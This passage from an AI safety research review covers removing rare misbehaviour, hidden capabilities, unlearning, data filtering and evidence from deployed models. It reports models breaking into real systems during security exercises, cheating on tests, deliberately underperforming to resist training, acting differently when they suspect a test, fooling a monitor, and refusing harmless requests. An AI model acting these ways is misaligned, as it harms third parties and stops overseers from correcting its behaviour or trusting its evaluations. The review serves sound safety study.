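2. If necessary, run a short round of SFT on good responses.
3. Cut the flagged responses off at random points, which gives a set of half-finished bad answers to each prompt.
4. Have the current model write several continuations of each half-finished answer, and several complete answers to the prompt on its own.
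5. Reward each continuation for reaching the right answer, and compare it only with others that began from the same point.
6. Update the model as in GRPO, leaving out the tokens that the researchers supplied.

PEARL starts from the middle of a bad answer, which makes the failure common again and should avoid much of the slowdown of ordinary RL. It also leaves the supplied tokens out of the update, so it doesn't lower the probability of text that the model would hardly ever write. This should reduce the risk of squeezing.

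The table compares PEARL with ordinary RL, SFT on correctly reasoned answers, and gradient ascent, which directly lowers the probability of the cheating responses. The accuracy figures are for questions with a misleading hint.

| | GPT-OSS-20B: cheating | Accuracy | Qwen3-4B: cheating | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.1% | 43.0% | 19.8% | 42.9% |
| After training to cheat | 70.3% | 14.0% | 71.9% | 9.7% |
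| Gradient ascent | 44.7% | 31.8% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| SFT | 5.9% | 51.1% | 3.9% | 45.6% |
| RL | 6.6% | 50.8% | 74.8% | 1.3% |
| SFT, then RL | 7.2% | 48.6% | 1.3% | 41.6% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 55.4% | 1.6% | 48.1% |

Gradient ascent had the lowest cheating rate on Qwen, but only because the model could no longer answer the questions. Plain RL failed on Qwen because there was too little good behaviour to reinforce. The model answered only 9.7% of hinted questions correctly, so even if all the questions were equally hard, about two thirds of groups of four responses would contain no correct answer. A round of SFT before RL solved this problem.

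The original models already followed misleading hints a fifth to a quarter of the time, so the researchers had strengthened an existing fault instead of adding a new one. PEARL reduced the rate to well below that of the original models, which partly answers the objection about planted flaws.

### Whether the behaviour comes back

He and colleagues then trained the repaired models further, either on examples of cheating or on 6,000 unrelated reasoning problems. These are the cheating rates for GPT-OSS-20B:

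| Further training | SFT | RL | PEARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.9% | 6.6% | 2.0% |
| 500 cheating examples | 7.5% | 9.4% | 5.8% |
| 2,000 cheating examples | 35.5% | 36.3% | 21.8% |
| 6,000 reasoning problems | 11.1% | 12.4% | 4.1% |

PEARL slowed the relapse but didn't prevent it. The unrelated problems roughly doubled the cheating rate for all three methods, so PEARL's effect faded no more slowly there than the others'. Its rate was still the lowest because it had started lowest.

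On Qwen3-4B, the effect of SFT lasted longer than that of PEARL. Both models cheated about 7.5% of the time after training on 500 cheating examples, but after 2,000 the SFT model cheated much less. He and colleagues suggest that SFT did well because its examples addressed the hint directly. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same kind of examples gave SFT no such advantage on GPT-OSS-20B. Unrelated training can also help. Plain RL had left the Qwen model cheating 74.8% of the time, and training on the reasoning problems cut that to 5.2%.

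PEARL's advantage was clearer when there was no trigger to target. He and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on insecure code, which caused emergent misalignment in 29.5% of its answers to open-ended questions. They then used 500 general safety examples to repair it. SFT reduced the rate to 3.8%, SFT followed by RL to 3.2%, and SFT followed by PEARL to 1.0%. After training on another 18,000 examples of insecure code, the rates were 14.8%, 6.3% and under 2%.

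Some of this gap comes from how much each method sampled. When plain RL sampled as many responses per prompt as PEARL, and neither had a round of SFT first, plain RL ended with 12 misaligned answers out of 800 (1.50%) and PEARL with one (0.12%). PEARL still did better, but 800 responses are far too few to measure rare failures.

PEARL also needs a supply of bad responses and a judge that can recognise them. A developer who knows the trigger can easily collect them from the model itself. If the failure is instead a rare result of sampling, someone would first have to build a model that misbehaves often, and the training would cover only the kinds of failure that model showed.

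### Learning to ignore a cue instead of judging it

He and colleagues trained and tested their models only on misleading hints. A model could pass those tests by ignoring every hint, including correct ones. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) looked for this side effect in *consistency training*, which teaches a model to give the same answer with and without a cue. They compared four versions on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. One trains the model to imitate the answers it gives without the cue. Two others train its internal activity or its attention to be the same with and without the cue. The last uses RL to make the model choose the suggested option about as often as it would without the cue.

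All four reduced the influence of the cue they were trained on, but correct cues lost about as much influence as wrong ones. On questions the models got wrong on their own, the drop for correct cues differed from the drop for wrong ones by −2 to +7 percentage points. In the grains example, a model trained this way might resist a user who insists on the wrong conversion but also ignore a pharmacist who supplies the right one.

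One obvious fix is to use training answers that take account of whether the cue is right. Gupta and colleagues tried this with the first version, and it mostly weakened the effect on all cues. The training's effect also depended on the cue's position. Every training cue came before the question, and when the researchers moved the cue to the end of the prompt, two of the methods removed less than a tenth of the errors it caused.

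The models also kept the mechanism behind the fault. A few attention heads, components that move information between parts of the text, carry the cue's influence to the answer. Resetting these heads to the values they take when the cue is absent corrected 60% to 91% of the errors that remained after training. Resetting random heads corrected at most 12%.

Gupta and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on harmless instructions, and the Gemma models lost between 19% and 45% of their improvement. This loss may not be a relapse, because the original Gemma model also followed cues more after the same fine-tuning. Subtracting that rise left no clear loss for any method. Some of the increase that He and colleagues saw after unrelated training may have the same cause. A test for relapse therefore needs to include the same further training for the original model.

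### How much the developer knows

Suppose that all ten expected cases of behaviour B in a billion queries come from one trigger that always causes the failure. If training cut B by the same proportion as PEARL cut cheating on GPT-OSS-20B (97%), it would avoid 9.7 million units of harm. Plain SFT, at 92%, would avoid 9.2 million, while halving the common fault A would avoid only 500,000. Finding the trigger therefore matters much more than choosing the best method, at least until further training brings the behaviour back. The developer should also include prompts on which the cue is right, or the model may learn to ignore it altogether.

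If the developer knows the behaviour but not the trigger, they can search for prompts that cause it, as Murray and colleagues do, or use general safety examples or latent adversarial training. All of these can reduce the behaviour. But if the search finds only near misses, training on them may hide the failure and remove the clues to its trigger. It would be safer to use the near misses to narrow down the trigger before training on any of them.

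When the developer knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour, there is nothing specific to search for. Broad training might still help, and so might something as arbitrary as training the model to answer like a pirate, but the developer couldn't tell whether it had worked, because the model could pass their tests either way. Prevention is more promising. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, and it complied with 90.9% of them. When they added a penalty for large changes to the first few tokens of a response, the rate was 10.9%. A company that lets customers fine-tune its models could apply this penalty without knowing the trigger. However, the penalty works by preserving refusals that the model has already learned, so it wouldn't stop a customer's data from teaching the model a wrong conversion for grains.

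## Latent capabilities that the model seldom shows

A trigger brings out something a model already does, but retraining can bring out skills that no known prompt reveals. A developer worried about what a model *could* do therefore needs to know more than its failure rate.

A model may never explain how to pick a lock because it refuses to, because nobody has asked, or because it lacks the knowledge. If other people can retrain the model, only a lack of knowledge makes the risk much lower.

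Donoway and three colleagues suggest telling a hidden skill from a missing one by how much information training has to supply. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026), they record the model's loss on each training example just before it learns from that example, and subtract the average loss of the finished model on new examples:

information absorbed = Σ (loss on example i before training on it − final test loss)

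If the model already has the skill, its loss should drop after a few examples, so the sum of the gap across examples stays small. The sum grows when training has to teach the skill, because the gap persists for many examples. Donoway and colleagues support this measure only with proofs and toy models, so it isn't yet a proven test for dangerous skills. But most experiments on latent capabilities rely on the same idea, that a hidden skill returns after little training.

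### What fine-tuning does to an old skill

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) looked inside small models to see what fine-tuning does to skills from pretraining. To know exactly which skills each model had, they compiled some models directly from short programs and trained others on strings of letters from an artificial grammar. One skill was counting how often the letter *a* appears in a string.

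Jain and colleagues then fine-tuned the models to count *b* instead. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string contained exactly one more *b* than *a*, so a model could get the right answer by counting *a* and adding one. Models that had hardly practised counting *b* in pretraining tended to learn this shortcut. Jain and colleagues call the extra step a *wrapper*, a small change on top of a skill that stays intact. After fine-tuning with smaller steps, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count *a*. Fine-tuning with larger steps sometimes changed the underlying computation too, so fine-tuning often produces a wrapper, but not always.

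They also studied small language models that write children's stories, a setting closer to a real safety problem. They taught one model to write stories with plot twists and then fine-tuned it not to. A comparison model had never seen a story with a twist. They then trained both models to write twists and measured how many of their stories had one.

| Training steps | Learned twists, then trained not to write them | Never learned twists |
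|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

The two models looked identical at the start, but the model with the suppressed skill regained it much faster than the comparison model learned it. The comparison model had caught up by 3,000 steps, so never having learned the skill only delayed that model. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from only 16 stories, so small differences mean little.

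### Password-locked models

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned larger models, with about 7 billion parameters, to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the hidden skill without using the password. Because they knew how well each model performed with the password, they could measure how much of the skill they had recovered.

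On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often restored most of the performance hidden behind the password. Multiple-choice tasks needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because each answer contains little information. Training on demonstrations in one subject also tended to restore performance in others, even when each subject had its own password. Poor demonstrations worked less well. A locked model trained on a weaker model's demonstrations usually outperformed the weaker model but did worse than it had with the password.

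Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to score answers. In one version, the model wrote 640 answers, the researchers fine-tuned it on the best 64, and they repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the coding skill. It did much worse on mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a model that could solve hardly any of the problems, so there were few correct answers to reinforce.

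A skill hidden by fine-tuning may be easier to unlock than one hidden for another reason. To check this, the researchers trained tiny models from scratch with the password built in. Unlocking them took two to four times as much data, though still only a little. However, a password is a very simple rule, and a naturally hidden skill may depend on the situation in more complicated ways.

### Models that hold back during training

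The locked models in that experiment imitated a weaker model. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) instead built models that follow a strategy for underperforming. RL can't reinforce high-reward answers that a model never tries. They use the term *exploration hacking* for when a model deliberately avoids such answers to influence its own training.

Researchers trained Qwen3-14B, an open model, to write code with subtle bugs whenever a task contained a sign that it came from a safety evaluation. The model passed about 65% of tests when the sign was absent and about 20% when it was present. Reinforcement learning restored the skill in a lightly trained version, but it did not improve performance on tasks with the sign in a version with more training.

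How much RL raised a model's accuracy depended more on the model's strategy than on how reliably the model followed it. On a multiple-choice test, one model learned to pick wrong answers and another learned to pick the shortest answer. RL raised the first model's accuracy from 25% to over 50% but had no effect on the second, even though the second followed its rule less consistently. This is a problem for developers who use RL to find out how dangerous a model could become, because a flat training curve might mean either that the model lacks the skill or that it never tries the right answers.

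Supervised fine-tuning didn't have this problem, because it supplies the answers. About 100 steps of training on good solutions from a smaller model fully restored the coding skill, even in the version that had resisted RL. There were also signs that the models had been performing below their ability. Adding a little random noise to the weights briefly improved performance on the marked tasks while making it worse on others, which wouldn't happen if the skill were missing.

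Jang and colleagues trained their models to hold back, so the experiments don't show that models would do so without that training. When given enough information about their training, some current frontier models reasoned explicitly about holding back, but that is much less than resisting a whole training run. Finding demonstrations may be the bigger practical difficulty. Developers can easily write good code for a 14-billion-parameter model to imitate, but they may have no good examples of a skill in which a model exceeds human experts.

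### Whether unlearning removes information

*Unlearning* methods try to remove knowledge from a finished model, for instance by training it to give useless predictions on text about a subject. A model that has unlearned lock-picking should fail a quiz about it, but so would a model that still knows the answers and has learned not to give them.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a way to distinguish these cases. They split the facts a model was supposed to have forgotten into two groups, chosen so that nobody could infer one group from the other. They retrained the model on the first group and tested it on the second. Retraining couldn't have taught the model the second group, so any improvement had to come from information still in the weights. The model recovered 88% of the accuracy it had before unlearning, so unlearning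 had left most of the information in place and mainly made it harder to access.

Some suppressed knowledge was fairly easy to recover. Doshi and Stickland (2024) tested two unlearning methods in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* and found that simple rewording, or putting five example questions in the prompt, could raise accuracy on the unlearned material more than tenfold. Training on unrelated data restored almost all the lost performance. Unlearning also made the models worse at other tasks, so suppression had a drawback even where it didn't last.

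### Filtering the pretraining data

A model that never reads about a subject should have no knowledge of it to recover. *Deep Ignorance* tested this by trying to keep knowledge related to biological threats out of models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The researchers searched every document for words from a blocklist. In the strictest version, they discarded every document with at least two of these words, which removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents and let the harmless ones back in. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

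The filtered models did much worse on questions about the removed subject and no worse on unrelated ones. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, which is over ten times as much as existing safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. Retraining on harmless Wikipedia articles didn't bring the knowledge back, but it quickly undid *circuit breaking*, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal activity when it processes text about the subject.

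This is the strongest evidence that removing knowledge works better than suppressing it. But 300 million tokens is less than 0.1 per cent of the models' pretraining data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* estimates that someone with suitable data and the skill to use it could reverse the filtering for less than $100 in computing costs, though many people would find the data and skill harder to get than the money.

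Filtering also can't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When the researchers put a relevant passage in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. A search tool could supply such passages automatically. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using the passage, but no combination of defences withstood both retraining and supplied passages. If the information is easy to find by searching, though, a person could find it without the model, so the model may add little to the danger.

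The researchers also tried to improve on filtering by training models on false information about the subject. This gave no convincing benefit over filtering alone and often made the filtered models better at the test questions. They suspect the false documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess well.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous topics, and found that filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered one did. This suggests that a model may not need to understand a dangerous request in order to refuse it, and that developers who filter training data can still add refusal training as a second layer.

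### Newer methods and larger models

The same study removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. Its largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, then predicted medical text no better than an ordinary model trained with one 7,000th of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to cutting computing power by a factor of about 30. These figures measure how little the model knows before anyone retrains it, not how long retraining takes.

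Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also used medicine and measured the retraining directly. Their own method filters documents, then uses some of the removed ones as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary pretraining steps, the model takes one step that makes medical text less likely. They counted how many tokens of medical papers each model had to be trained on before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

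| Method | Tokens needed, 113-million-parameter model | Tokens needed, 1-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 130,000 | 100,000 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 170,000 | 150,000 |
| Word-level filtering | 160,000 | 230,000 |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 390,000 | 2,090,000 |

In the larger model, retraining took about 20 times as long after suppression during pretraining as after filtering alone, and suppression did very little damage to the model's predictions of other text. The limited damage is surprising, because training directly against unwanted text often harms a finished model. One likely reason is that the ordinary training steps between suppression steps repair most of the damage. The added protection is less impressive on medical questions, where the suppressed model and the one with word-level filtering ended up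 about equal after longer retraining.

Two million tokens is also only about as much text as 15 novels. The two studies measured different things, so their results don't show that these models are far weaker than those in *Deep Ignorance*. Predicting medical papers well depends partly on knowing their style and vocabulary, which a model can learn much faster than the facts needed for a quiz.

Evidence is mixed on whether filtering becomes harder to undo as models grow. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The larger filtered models fell further behind unfiltered ones on the removed subjects and recovered less after retraining. But every model was retrained on the same half a million tokens, a smaller share of a larger model's pretraining data, so the design explains some of the weaker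 recovery. In the *DETER* experiments, the number of tokens needed to undo filtering alone fell slightly with size, though each token takes more compute to process in a larger model.

Among protein models with up to 3 billion parameters, the computing cost of reversing a filter rose with model size, but was still less than $80 for the largest. These models are all smaller than those in *Deep Ignorance*, and Roland and colleagues say that nobody has verified their trends at the scale of frontier models.

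Another practical drawback of filtering is that a company has to pretrain two models if it wants to give virologists one that knows virology and everyone else one that doesn't. Roland and colleagues instead add a small removable module for each sensitive subject and direct most of what the model learns about that subject into it. The company can then switch modules on for approved users. With complete labels, this worked about as well as training separate filtered models, at a fifth of the cost in their five-version experiment.

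When half the training data had no labels, the modular method was much better than filtering at removing the targeted subjects. The filtered models were as good at those subjects as an ordinary model that had done 85% of its training, compared with 60% for the modular model. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports a similar advantage for a related method when some labels are wrong. Tolerating missing or wrong labels matters because nobody can label trillions of tokens perfectly.

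### Who can retrain the model

The value of suppressing a hidden skill depends on what other people can do to the model. Refusal training might, for instance, reduce how often a model gives lock-picking instructions from one in 1,000 requests to one in a million.

If the model is closed and users can only send it prompts, this does improve safety. Someone who sends 1,000 requests now has a 0.1% chance of getting the instructions, down from 63%. The knowledge is still in the weights, but that matters little as long as nobody outside the company can retrain them. The company can also screen prompts, watch for repeated attempts and fix weaknesses as it finds them. The protection has to cover unusual prompts too, because a jailbreak that works one time in fifty makes the one-in-a-million figure irrelevant. The protection weakens considerably if the company lets customers fine-tune the model,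 or if someone steals the weights.

Filtering is less urgent for a closed model, but it makes the company less dependent on the model's refusals. It can also work well with access controls. Since a filtered model can still use information in its prompt, *Deep Ignorance* suggests that a company could connect the model to a database of sensitive material for trusted users only.

Refusal training protects less once a model's weights are released, because fine-tuning could make the model almost certain to give the instructions, whether the chance started at one in 1,000 or one in a million. Refusal training still helps with people who use the downloaded model as it is, including those who might ask for something dangerous on impulse. But against anyone prepared to retrain the model, both refusal training and current unlearning methods provide little more than the appearance of safety.

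Filtering delays people who want to restore a capability, but experiments so far suggest that the delay isn't very long. The cost of retraining may deter some people, and the difficulty of finding the data may deter more. But only one person has to succeed, because they can publish the retrained model for everyone else, and the developer can't recall the original. Filtering is still worth doing before a release, since it takes few resources and lasts much longer than the alternatives. A developer who would consider the release unacceptable without filtering should probably not rely on filtering to make it acceptable.

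Suppression can also fail without an attack, when a developer trains the model further. A company might suppress a skill, train the model on customer service conversations, and find that the skill has returned, much as cheating partly returned after unrelated training in the experiments by He and colleagues. In this case, suppression after pretraining lasts only until the next round of training. If the company then relies on safety tests from before that round, the model will seem safer than it is.

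The company can reduce this risk by applying the suppression last and testing again after every later change. Filtering is more durable here than against an attacker, because the company controls the new data and can filter it too, whereas an attacker could train the model on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats.

Suppression can also mislead the company about its own model, because ordinary tests no longer show how much a model knows about a subject once it refuses every question on it. The company should therefore measure the skill before suppressing it, and keep an unsuppressed copy in secure storage for comparison. To check whether the suppressed model still has the skill, the company should try fine-tuning it on good demonstrations as well as RL, since the models that Jang and colleagues built would have appeared incapable in a test that used RL alone.

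## Evidence from deployed models on side effects

Most of the experiments so far used small models, planted flaws or both. Developers' accounts of their released models rarely come from controlled experiments, but they cover failures that reached real people. They also give some idea of how safety training affects ordinary refusals and the tests themselves.

### Break-ins during security tests

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, where a model has to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

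In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 registered an account with PyPI, the main public repository for Python software, and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. In another incident, Opus 4.7 came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one in its exercise, downloaded the real company's user data and deleted an account.

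Seven runs produced the four incidents, and a search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. That is about one run in 69 million, nearly as rare as behaviour B. But when Anthropic simulated an exercise that Mythos 5 couldn't solve within the rules, the model did something severely harmful in 82% of runs.

The 82% is probably too high, because the simulation used an automated auditor that was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The rate was lower in a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately switched on internet access for its own exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%).

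Anthropic attributed the four incidents to recklessness and *biased reasoning*, which means interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. Mythos 5 kept writing that the real internet was a simulation. When researchers edited the transcript to make this less plausible, the model carried on much as before until the evidence that the internet was real became unambiguous.

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it had permission. When researchers replayed the moment it found the company, it engaged with the company's systems 69% of the time. With extra evidence that the company was real, the rate was 67%. A notice forbidding access cut it to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero. Training Opus 4.7 to recognise real systems would therefore have done little good, although Mythos 5 seemed to need that training.

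Even for Mythos 5, a mistaken belief can't be the whole explanation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied simulated versions of the UK incident. The model frequently attacked people even in situations where it said, if asked directly, that this would harm them.

Even so, more training may not have been the best use of Anthropic's effort. Anthropic believes the four incidents wouldn't have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended, and fixing a connection takes far less work than retraining a model. The classifiers that screen Claude Fable 5, a released model, would also have blocked the three incidents Anthropic studied in depth.

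However, monitoring also has weaknesses. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions when it couldn't read the model's reasoning, but only about 1% when it could, because the reasoning led it to treat everything as unreal.

### The training that Anthropic left out

Anthropic already had some training tasks, called *alignment environments*, meant to teach a model when to stop. To make one, the company takes an ordinary task and adds a legitimate obstacle that makes the task impossible. It then rewards the model only for accepting failure without trying to get round the obstacle.

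Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with early forms of these environments and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs. Anthropic chose that version because employees found it much more usable and there was weak evidence that the environments made a model lazy. The company now considers this choice a mistake and doubts that the environments caused much of the laziness.

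A company could understandably make this choice, because anyone who used both versions could notice the difference in usability, while much of the benefit of the environments lay in a situation nobody had tested. Anthropic had never run a security exercise that had no solution within the rules and gave mixed signals about whether it was real.

Anthropic later took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through RL and trained it on a larger and more varied set of alignment environments. It then compared the models on 12 scenarios designed to provoke biased reasoning, with scores from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). The average was 5.2 at the midpoint, 4.1 for the final Mythos 5 and 2.8 for the copy. With the extra environments, the score therefore improved about twice as much after the midpoint as it did in the original training.

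Of these accounts, this one comes closest to an experiment that varies the amount of safety training. But Anthropic changed the number and variety of environments together, and the result may not carry over to break-ins. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 had worse scores for biased reasoning than Mythos 5, yet they did something severely harmful in only 21% and 22% of the simulated exercises. Biased reasoning alone can't explain why Mythos 5 behaved so much worse, so reducing it might not have prevented the attack.

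The behaviour had also looked minor during training. In about one in 4,000 of Mythos 5's RL episodes, the model justified a reckless or dishonest action by saying that the website or application was fake, which was true in training. The rate fell as training went on.

### Refusing harmless requests

*Over-refusal* means turning down a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. For example, a model might refuse to tell a tenant who has locked herself out how to open her own door, because a burglar might ask the same question.

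Safety training can make a model refuse harmless requests because the model may learn any rule that fits its examples. If every training prompt about locks comes from a burglar, "refuse whenever someone mentions locks" fits as well as "refuse to help burglars". More prompts from burglars won't correct the rule, because refusing is the right response to all of them. Refusals also tend to begin with the same few words, so each example may make that opening more likely on other prompts. To teach the difference, the developer has to include harmless requests that look suspicious and reward the model for answering them, as Liu and colleagues did in their self-play experiments.

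Reflection reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. Many of these harmless requests presumably look suspicious, because a model that didn't comply with almost a fifth of ordinary requests would be too annoying to use. Reflection places Beam on the *Pareto frontier* of open-weight models, meaning that no other such model does better on one measure without doing worse on the other. Of the models on the frontier, Beam refuses or redirects the largest share of harmful requests.

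A simple calculation shows what it might take to push the refusal rate higher. Suppose a model gives each request a danger score and refuses anything above a cut-off, and that the scores of harmless and harmful requests follow two bell curves of equal width. Beam's figures would put the centres of the curves about 2.12 standard deviations apart. If training only lowers the cut-off, then

harmless requests answered = Φ(2.12 − Φ⁻¹(harmful requests refused))

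where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives:

| Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|
| 88.9% (Beam) | 81.5% (Beam) |
| 95% | 68% |
| 99% | 42% |
| 99.9% | 17% |

Real scores won't follow such neat curves, especially in the tails, so the lower rows are only illustrations. They still show why a developer shouldn't keep lowering the cut-off to eliminate the last few failures. Training on pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless, could instead move the curves apart and improve both figures.

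Beam's figures can't show how much of its over-refusal comes from safety training, because they describe a single finished model. The experiment by Jagadeesh and colleagues, in which extra training nearly doubled refusals in everyday chats, is more informative. But that training rewarded good conduct in general, so training on many harmful prompts might have a larger effect.

### When a better score is less informative

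After the incidents, Anthropic added simulated versions of the exercise to its standard pre-release tests. It is also expanding its training on impossible tasks. Both responses are reasonable, but a test becomes less informative the more the training resembles it.

Suppose half of a developer's candidate models have a dangerous disposition. Models without it pass a test 95% of the time, and models with it pass 20% of the time. A model that passes then has a 17% chance of having the disposition.

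Now suppose the developer trains all the candidates on scenarios like the test, until the faulty ones also pass 95% of the time. The average pass rate rises from 57.5% to 95%. But if the faulty models have only learned how to behave in such scenarios, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being faulty, the same as before the test. The training may have fixed some of the faulty models, but the test can't show how many.

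Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on scenarios like its blackmail test, may be a real case. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes further evidence from the model's system card, the developer's report on its abilities and risks. Researchers found internal features that became more prominent during alignment training, many of them linked to fake or suspicious content. When they suppressed some of these features, the model was less likely to mention being tested and misbehaved more. So its good behaviour seems to have depended partly on suspecting a test, although suppressing features can also disrupt a model in other ways.

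The scores for biased reasoning are more trustworthy because the test didn't exist when Anthropic trained the models, so the company can't have trained them to pass it. This is a good reason to keep some evaluations out of training. Biased reasoning was much less common in the newest models than in most older ones, even though Anthropic hadn't been tracking it closely before the incidents.

However, a developer can't leave a known dangerous fault in a released model just because it's a useful warning sign, since the model could break into people's systems. After incidents involving a model that works on long tasks, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and turned the failures it had seen into new evaluations. Better results on these evaluations led to safer behaviour when the model went back into use.

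This is the strongest reply to the worry about lost warning signs, because OpenAI checked the result in real use instead of relying on the same test. But OpenAI also improved its monitoring and alignment training around the same time, so it's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from working on the evaluations.

Developers can try to satisfy both demands by training on some examples of a fault and testing on others that look very different. For instance, they could train on impossible coding tasks and keep impossible security exercises for testing. Replaying real conversations also helps, because developers can draw new ones for each release. Williams and colleagues also search the replayed conversations for faults that nobody has listed. They found that this would have revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 before its release.

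Even an evaluation that stays out of training gradually becomes less useful. A developer that repeatedly compares versions of a model and keeps the best scorer is selecting for any trait that helps a model pass the test, including the ability to recognise the test.

### Models that reason about being tested

A model can learn to recognise a test even without being trained on it. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Schoen and Nitishinskaya, traces how this happened in o3, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Schoen and colleagues had earlier found that o3 sometimes wrote remarks like "This looks like a test of alignment", and that such reasoning affected how often it misbehaved.

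The later study found that this kind of reasoning rose from 2% to 20.6% of responses on alignment tests during RL meant to improve the model's abilities, before OpenAI had given it any safety training. A developer therefore can't prevent test awareness just by keeping tests out of safety training.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya use *metagaming* to mean any reasoning about grading or oversight from outside the scenario. They compared the model late in this RL with the released o3, which had also received alignment training.

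| Test | Responses with metagaming | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log to meet a target | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Underperforming to avoid losing abilities | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

OpenAI can't yet tell whether the fall from 95.2% to 0.7% happened because the model learned to behave well for good reasons or because it just stopped writing its metagaming down. On the other test, a fairly uncommon behaviour became about six times as common between the two versions, and it persisted when the researchers varied the test.

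*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* also warns that if developers turn misbehaviour they catch in use into new evaluations, and then work to improve the scores, they could select for models that misbehave only where they don't expect to be caught. OpenAI's success with evaluations based on real incidents doesn't rule this out, because failures its monitors missed wouldn't appear in either the evaluations or the follow-up.

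The newest models seem more aware of tests. In Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the model's internal activity suggested that test awareness had shaped a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test covered by AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

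These percentages don't show whether evaluation awareness made the models behave better or worse. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the system card for giving little or no estimate of the effect's size or direction.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), Hsu and Arnesen compared six models in safety evaluations and in similar real situations, where an agent had to respond to a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Models did substantially better when they were told what the evaluation measured, and worse when they were told the wrong purpose. A model that misunderstands a test can therefore look more dangerous than it is.

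In an informal experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice used one sentence to tell Claude Fable 5.2 that its environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, and the model's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same sentence lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. This may be compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's results, because the sentence hints at what the benchmark measures as well as revealing that the environment is a benchmark. But peralice did the work in a couple of days, used one environment for this comparison and calls the findings very tentative.

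Fable 5.2 also cheated very little on most of peralice's other tests, which were designed to tempt it. But it did exploit a weak grader in an ordinary programming task that happened to have one. Someone who saw only the first results might have concluded that Anthropic had nearly solved the problem.

### What observation can't establish

Successive releases differ in size, data and safety training, and developers almost never release an otherwise identical model without the safety training. People can therefore disagree about why a newer model behaves better. In Anthropic's simulated exercises, Opus 5 did something severely harmful in 31% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33%, both far less often than Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disagree about whether newer models improved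 because of better training or because they knew about the test.

In Anthropic's simulation, the newer models took severely harmful actions only after saying, correctly, that the environment was fake. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend still counting such cases as important evidence of misalignment. This seems sensible because Mythos 5 said that the real internet was fake.

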